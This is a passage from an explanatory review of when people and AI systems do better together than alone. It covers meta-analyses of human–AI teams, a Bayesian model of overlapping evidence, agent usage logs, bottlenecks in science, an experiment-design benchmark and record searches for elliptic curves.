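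The oracle's success is weak evidence for this, because knowing the future makes almost any second option valuable. If each of two moves wins half the time, whoever proposes it, a manager that knows how both games will end wins 75% of the time. If three such choices arise in a game, and each offers a fresh 50% chance when the current line is losing, the manager wins 94% of the time. The second player needs no special insight to produce these gains. The researchers acknowledge that a real team could not use such a manager, because nobody has an exact copy of the opponent.

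One way to test for a human contribution would be to replace Maia's suggestions with Leela's own second choices, or with those of an engine as strong as Maia that doesn't imitate people. If the oracle gained just as much, its gain would come from foresight alone. The study didn't make this comparison. The oracle picked Maia's moves sparingly, but a manager that benefited mainly from foresight might do the same.

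The learned manager is better evidence, since it used only the position. Its success suggests that Maia and Leela are good at different things, at least when they are about equally strong. But it was trained for this team and this opponent, and two engines with different styles might complement each other just as well.

### What experiments with people find on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments used different measures, the researchers converted the results to Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. A positive value means the team did better than the alternative.

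| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Team compared with the person alone | +0.64 |
| Team compared with the better of the two | −0.23 |
| … when the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| … when the AI system was better alone | −0.54 |
| … in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| … in tasks that involved creating something | +0.19 (could be chance) |

On average, teams of people and AI did better than people alone (augmentation) but not better than the stronger partner alone (complementarity). The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. One set of experiments used the same design and equally accurate AI for different tasks. The AI recognised 73% of fake hotel reviews, people 55% and the team 69%. With pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% and the team 90%.

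Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI system. The override arithmetic is consistent with this. If errors are independent, the hotel reviewers had about twice as many chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one as to correct a wrong one, whereas the bird-watchers had more chances to correct a wrong one. The result may also depend on who makes the final decision. People made it in more than 95% of the systems, so a person who didn't fully trust a better AI system lowered the team's result toward what they would have achieved alone.

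The average changed over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss compared with the better partner. *AutoAnalysis*, the synthesis on generative AI mentioned earlier, covers 420 papers up to October 2026. In it, Vaccaro and colleagues put the difference between the team and the better partner at −0.35, and between the team and the person alone at +0.53. The first figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI system alone. The synthesis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it provides little evidence about the newest models.

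Two of its findings suggest how teams could do better. Teams improved more on both the person alone and the better partner when the person and the AI system handled different parts of the task. They also improved more on the person alone when the AI system gave explanations, although the 2024 analysis had found no such effect. Both findings are correlations across very different experiments. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers should also test how people learn to work with AI, since a person needs experience to discover when their partner is unreliable.

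### Dividing cases and combining estimates

Dividing the work can help even if the person is worse on average, provided they are better at some recognisable type of case. Suppose that 95% of cases are routine, and the AI system gets 97% of those right but only 57% of the unusual ones, for an overall accuracy of 95%. If a person who is right 70% of the time on both types handles the unusual cases, the team's accuracy rises to about 95.7%. The person only has to recognise which cases are unusual, not work out who is right in each one.

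This gain disappears if the AI system is at least as good as its human partner on every type of case. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a proof by Donahue and others that the team then cannot outperform the AI system alone, as long as the team's result on each type of case lies between those of its members.

A team can avoid this limit by combining the two answers instead of choosing one. Suppose an AI system estimates a quantity with a typical error of 1 and a person with a typical error of 3, and the errors are independent. Their average squared errors are 1 and 9. A weighted average that gives the person 10% of the weight has an average squared error of 0.9² × 1 + 0.1² × 9 = 0.9, lower than the AI system's 1. Equal weights would raise it to 2.5. The weaker partner can help here without knowing when the stronger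 one is wrong, but only if the team weights their estimate appropriately.

Combining yes-or-no judgments can also produce stronger evidence. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. After one positive result, the probability of disease is only 6.5%. If both flag the same patient and their errors are independent, the probability is 83%, which may be enough to justify treatment. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of only one or the other, because doctors and AI models made different kinds of error that partly cancelled out.

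### When both partners know the same things

The rare disease example comes from *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), which studies partners whose evidence is not independent. In its model, a person and an AI system each estimate an unknown quantity by averaging equally informative clues, some of which both have. The overlap λ is the fraction of the AI system's clues that the person already has.

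The person knows how accurate both averages are but treats them as independent, and so counts the shared clues twice. A doctor makes this mistake if she treats an AI system's diagnosis as confirmation of her own when both rely on the same X-ray.

Let h be the number of clues the person has, a the number the AI system has and s = λa the number they share. Both partners also know what is typical for such cases, which is worth another c clues. If a single clue has an error variance of σ², the average squared errors are

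- σ² / (c + h) for the person alone;
- σ² / (c + a) for the AI system alone;
- σ² (T + 2s) / T², where T = c + h + a, for the person with the AI system's help.

The term 2s represents the loss due to overlap. The table shows an example in which c = h = 6, σ² = 1,000 and the person already has two thirds of the AI system's clues. The person alone has an error of 83.3. The last column shows the lowest error the person could achieve by allowing for the overlap.

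| AI system's clues (shared) | AI system alone | Person with AI, double-counting | Person with AI, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (2) | 111.1 | 84.4 | 80.5 |
| 6 (4) | 83.3 | 80.2 | 75.8 |
| 9 (6) | 66.7 | 74.8 | 66.7 |

When the AI system has three clues, the person does slightly worse with its help than alone, because it adds one new clue and leads them to count two old ones twice. With six clues, the team does better than either partner alone. With nine, the team still does better than the person alone, but the AI system alone does best.

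Complementarity therefore exists only if the AI system becomes useful to the person before it becomes good enough to bypass them. In this example, that range runs from four clues to about 6.6. If the partners share only half of the AI system's clues, it is useful from the start and the upper limit is about 8.5. If they share three quarters or more, the range disappears, and the better partner should always work alone. The AI system overtakes the person at six clues, so a weaker person who double-counts can improve the result only while the gap is fairly small.

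A person who allowed for the overlap between their clues and the AI system's would never make the result worse. They would help whenever they knew something the system didn't, and would add nothing in the last row of the table, where the system already has all their clues. Training people to recognise shared evidence, or designing AI systems to report mainly what the person doesn't know, would therefore widen the range of cases in which the person helps.

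Amin and colleagues conclude that as AI improves, bypassing a person who keeps double-counting eventually becomes better. They assume that the overlap λ stays the same as the AI system gains clues. But their formula implies that bypassing the person can be better only if the AI system has more than half of the person's clues. Suppose the AI system has 60 clues, including only two of the person's six. The team's error is then 14.7, and the AI system's error alone is 15.2. So a much weaker partner with imperfect judgement can keep adding a little if the AI system can't access most of what they know.

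A doctor's observations at the bedside may be information the AI system lacks, but they could lose their value if new sensors made them available to the system. Nobody has yet measured the overlap between what people and AI systems know in the way the model requires, so it is unclear how much of people's knowledge is out of the systems' reach in real jobs. The model also assumes that the person knows exactly how accurate each partner is. Someone who gave their own estimate too much weight would do worse than the model predicts.

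### Reasons to take part that do not depend on ability

A team might want more than accuracy from its weaker member. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that complementarity can be measured only once the right answers are known, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust the AI system about the patient in front of her. It also leaves out fairness, accountability and the time people spend checking. Considering these factors can weaken the case for human participation as well as strengthen it. For example, an accuracy gain of half a percentage point may not be worth an hour of an expert's time.

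*The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons for people to take part even if AI systems are better at every task. One is accountability. A doctor who must answer for a treatment needs to be able to inspect the recommendation and approve or refuse it. Another is learning, as when a student works through a proof that a program could supply. People may also value discovering or making something themselves.

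Accountability is a weaker reason to keep a person involved if they can't judge what they are approving. A doctor who overrules a system that is right 99% of the time will usually make things worse for the patient, and one who approves everything provides no check. An institution could instead hold the developer or the hospital responsible. But a person with the power to refuse can still catch problems unrelated to the accuracy of the diagnosis, such as a treatment the patient doesn't want. Learning is also a weaker reason when people can practise on past cases, as they often can, because their mistakes there harm nobody.

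Fourati and colleagues mainly argue that people often don't know exactly what they want until they see some possibilities. For example, someone asks an AI system for a picture of a modern coffee shop, looks at several versions and realises that they would prefer a warm neighbourhood café. They have changed what counts as a good result rather than corrected an error, since the AI system drew what they asked for. The override arithmetic doesn't apply here, because until the person has formed a view, there is no right answer that the AI system could pick 99% of the time.

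Fourati and colleagues argue that comparing options can create a preference the person didn't have before. Someone who cares equally about quality and cost, for example, may give more weight to quality after seeing that the options all cost about the same. The researchers accept that in other cases the person may have wanted the café all along but had trouble saying so, and a better AI system would have guessed it.

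A stronger objection is that an AI system might predict how the person's preferences would develop and produce the café straight away. The researchers reply that the person might reject it because they haven't made the comparisons that would have led them to want it. If the AI system persuades them with an explanation, they have still helped form the goal, but in a single exchange.

This reply preserves the principle only by letting very little count as participation. If hearing one persuasive explanation is enough, the argument gives no reason to keep people involved once they are convinced. It also doesn't apply to tasks with a settled goal, such as transcribing speech, which the researchers agree can be automated. They haven't yet tested the theory experimentally, but they propose to show people with similar initial goals different sequences of suggestions and check whether they end up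 wanting different things.

If they do, the result will also show how easily an AI system can steer them. Fourati and colleagues warn that a system may narrow the options too early or favour those that suit the company behind it, and that people may later mistake its priorities for their own. They therefore want people to be able to see how their goal has changed, return to earlier versions and reject the direction the system suggests. People don't need to be better at the task than the system to do this, but they do need enough time and understanding to notice that their goal has changed.

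## What happens when people work with stronger AI agents in practice?

In most of the experiments on complementarity, an AI system gave an answer and a person made the final decision. AI agents in the workplace can also write text and run code themselves, so people have to decide how much work to hand over and how closely to check it.

### Making advertisements with a person or an agent

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) paired 2,234 people online with either another person or an agent based on GPT-4o. Each team had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The partners shared a chat window and a workspace, where both could write text and choose or generate images. The agent could do everything a person could except submit the finished advertisement. The researchers didn't tell people whether their partner was a person or an AI until afterwards,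 but 94.5% of those with an AI partner guessed correctly.

The teams made 11,024 advertisements, and about 1,200 other people rated them on a 7-point scale. The table compares people who had an AI partner with people who had a human partner.

| Measure | Difference with an AI partner |
|---|---|
| Advertisements per person | +50% |
| Rating of the text | +0.33 points |
| Rating of the images | −0.13 points |
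| Messages sent per person | +62% |
| Share of messages about the task | +25% |
| Share of social or emotional messages | −18% |
| Person's own edits to the text | −62% |

The first figure measures output per person. It works out at about 5.8 advertisements each for people working with the agent and 3.8 each for people working with another person, so two people together made about 7.7, more than one person with the agent. The experiment had no group of people working alone, who might have made more than 3.8 each because they had nobody to consult. It therefore shows that the agent could partly replace a second person, but not how much the agent added to what one person could do alone.

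In their messages, people directed the agent more than they worked alongside it. For example, they asked it for a picture of a professional at a desk, while human pairs discussed which colour to use and apologised for coffee breaks. People still did a good deal of the writing. The agent wrote about 58% of the text, compared with an average of 50% for a human partner.

People who delegated more to the agent got higher ratings for their text but not for their images, and their advertisements were more alike. Sending more messages about the task was associated with higher ratings in human-AI teams and lower ratings in human pairs. These are correlations, and people who are used to AI may both delegate more and give better instructions. Based on the ratings, it may be better to leave the text to the agent and the images to the person, but GPT-4o is an old model and newer ones may not be as weak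 at images.

Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social media platform X, which displayed them 4.9 million times. Among advertisements with similar ratings, the type of team made no significant difference to how often people clicked, the cost per click or how long people viewed the report. The differences in ratings between the types of team were also too small to matter much. One extra point for text raised the click rate by 0.007 percentage points, from an average of about 0.15%, so the human-AI teams' lead of 0.33 points corresponds to an increase of about 0.002 percentage points. One extra point for the image reduced the cost per click by 29 cents, so the human pairs' lead corresponds to a reduction of about 4 cents.

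### What people hand over and what they check

Company logs cover newer agents and work that people chose themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. In a typical session, the person wrote about four prompts, and the agent took around ten actions after each one.

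People who knew more about the task handed over more at a time. An expert's prompt led the agent to take about 12 actions, and a novice's about five. Experts also recovered better from problems. In sessions where something went wrong, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. Experience as a programmer mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, 34% were verified successes for people in software jobs and 29% for people in other jobs.

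Novices had a verified success in 15% of their sessions, and people with at least intermediate knowledge in 28 to 33%. Part of this gap may come from how Anthropic measured it. Claude rated each person's expertise from the transcript, partly by what they asked it to verify, and a success counted as verified only if there was evidence such as passing tests. Asking for tests could therefore raise both a person's expertise rating and their rate of verified success. When partial successes were included, the gap was proportionally smaller, with 77% for novices and 91 to 92% for the others. Anthropic also couldn't observe whether anyone later used the code.

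Scientists are selective about which AI answers they check. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. They may have checked some of the other answers outside the chat, for example by running code that ChatGPT wrote.

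People use AI for important work too. A Stanford team studied roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude in a programme run by Anthropic. More than half involved tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo. The person set the direction in nearly three quarters of the conversations, and people usually adapted Claude's output before using it.

These logs record what people did, but not how much time AI saved them. In the same programme, the evaluation group METR is comparing how long tasks took with Claude Code against Claude's guesses at how long they would have taken without AI. Early results suggest that newer models save more time. Claude's guesses correlated with developers' actual times in an earlier study, but the time saved is still partly an estimate.

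### How the human part limits the whole

Suppose a job takes ten hours, and people have to do two hours of it themselves. If an agent does the other eight hours' work ten times faster, it needs 0.8 hours. The job now takes 2.8 hours, so it is about 3.6 times faster. Even an agent that needed no time at all would leave the two hours of human work, so the job can never be more than five times faster. In general, the speedup is

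1 / (h + (1 − h)/k),

where h is the human share of the original work and k is how many times faster the agent does the rest. Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law.

Once the agent is fast, making it faster saves little time. Doubling its speed again would shorten the job from 2.8 hours to 2.4. Giving it one of the person's two hours of work would shorten the job to 1.9 hours, a speedup of 5.3. If the person needs an extra hour to check the agent's work, the job takes 3.8 hours instead of 2.8, and the speedup falls to 2.6.

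A person can also start a second job while the agent works on the first. But each job still takes two hours of the person's time, so they can finish at most five jobs in the ten hours that one job used to take.

### More ideas than scientists can test

Science seems to have a bottleneck of this kind. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that 44% also said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

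Scientists who saved time with AI estimated that it saved them just under seven hours a week on average, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). They spent most of this time on more research, but 89% of them used more than a tenth of it to check the AI's output, and 46% used more than a quarter.

How much work it takes to check an AI's output depends on the field. As Hall points out, a mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to make a protein and test it in a living system to confirm what it does. If AI proposes ten times as many proteins but the laboratory still tests the same number, the main result is a longer queue of untested proteins.

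These survey figures are all self-reported. Ju and Aral counted advertisements, but nobody timed the scientists, who came from online panels that may include too many frequent AI users. A backlog can also grow because a laboratory has lost staff or money. A longer list of ideas isn't necessarily bad, since it gives scientists more to choose from. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but this is only a forecast.

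### Choosing which experiments to run

When scientists can't test every idea, they have to judge which ones to test, and many people expect this to remain a human task even if AI does the rest. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this judgement with eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. A human expert or an AI model acted as the planner, describing experiments in words and interpreting the results. A separate AI agent, the same one for every planner, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing time on one chip.

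The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. If a model needed 20 hours to match a score that took the expert 40, it counted as twice as efficient. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, while the experts' attempts cost $9,123, including their pay.

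This measured outcome is strong evidence against the claim that designing experiments will remain a human task. The best models' efficiency has also doubled about every three months since December 2025, although the quality of their final results has risen more slowly.

However, the researchers supplied the problems and a clear score for each. In four of the tasks, they withheld the score from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts had been able to see their scores.

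The experts were also better at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest ones first measured how much the results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. The model Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also combined several training runs in one experiment, while people typically changed one thing at a time. It usually cancelled a run only because of a bug.

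Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 of the models' submissions by originality. None contained a component new to the research literature, and none of the experts' submissions did either. Most of them combined known methods, and the rest adjusted or modified existing ones.

Choosing which problem to work on may still be harder for AI. Anthropic describes a test called TASTE, made up of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, with a label showing which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time, and the best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The test doesn't measure which proposals would have led to better results.

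Scientists already share the choice of what to research with AI. OpenAI's summary of the ChatGPT study reports that 68% of the scientists used the chatbot to develop research ideas. They often asked it what to investigate when exploring a new direction, but when working on a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. Neither TasteVal nor TASTE tested a person and a model together, so it is unknown whether an expert would improve or worsen Opus 5.5's choices.

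### A record search built on a human idea

The search for high-rank elliptic curves shows how hard it can be to tell who contributed what. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is roughly the number of independent starting points needed to find all solutions in which x and y are fractions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and nobody knows whether rank has an upper limit.

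In 2006 the mathematician Noam Elkies found an elliptic curve of rank at least 28, and in 2024 he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell, who work at Anthropic, announced curves of rank at least 30 and 31. Three curves of rank at least 32 have since been found. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* credits Claude, which took days to beat a record that had taken mathematicians years.

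Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes people doing a larger share of the work. All the new curves came from a technique that Elkies developed in 2006, slicing a particular surface to find promising curves. The mathematician Andrej Dujella calls AI "a real participant in the search" but points out that a person constructed the surface that made the records possible. Dujella's record table, *Rank ≥ 32*, credits one of the top curves to Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li. Li, a chip engineer and amateur number theorist, also found several other surfaces that work about as well as the original.

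The search was so fast partly because people had done the slow part 20 years earlier. Li estimates that he and others have now searched about 10 billion billion curves. But searching faster can't settle whether ranks have a limit, because there are always more curves to search. Settling it would probably take a new idea, and Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, sees no sign that any person or computer has one. The idea could come from an AI system, since AI systems have already solved open problems in other areas of mathematics.
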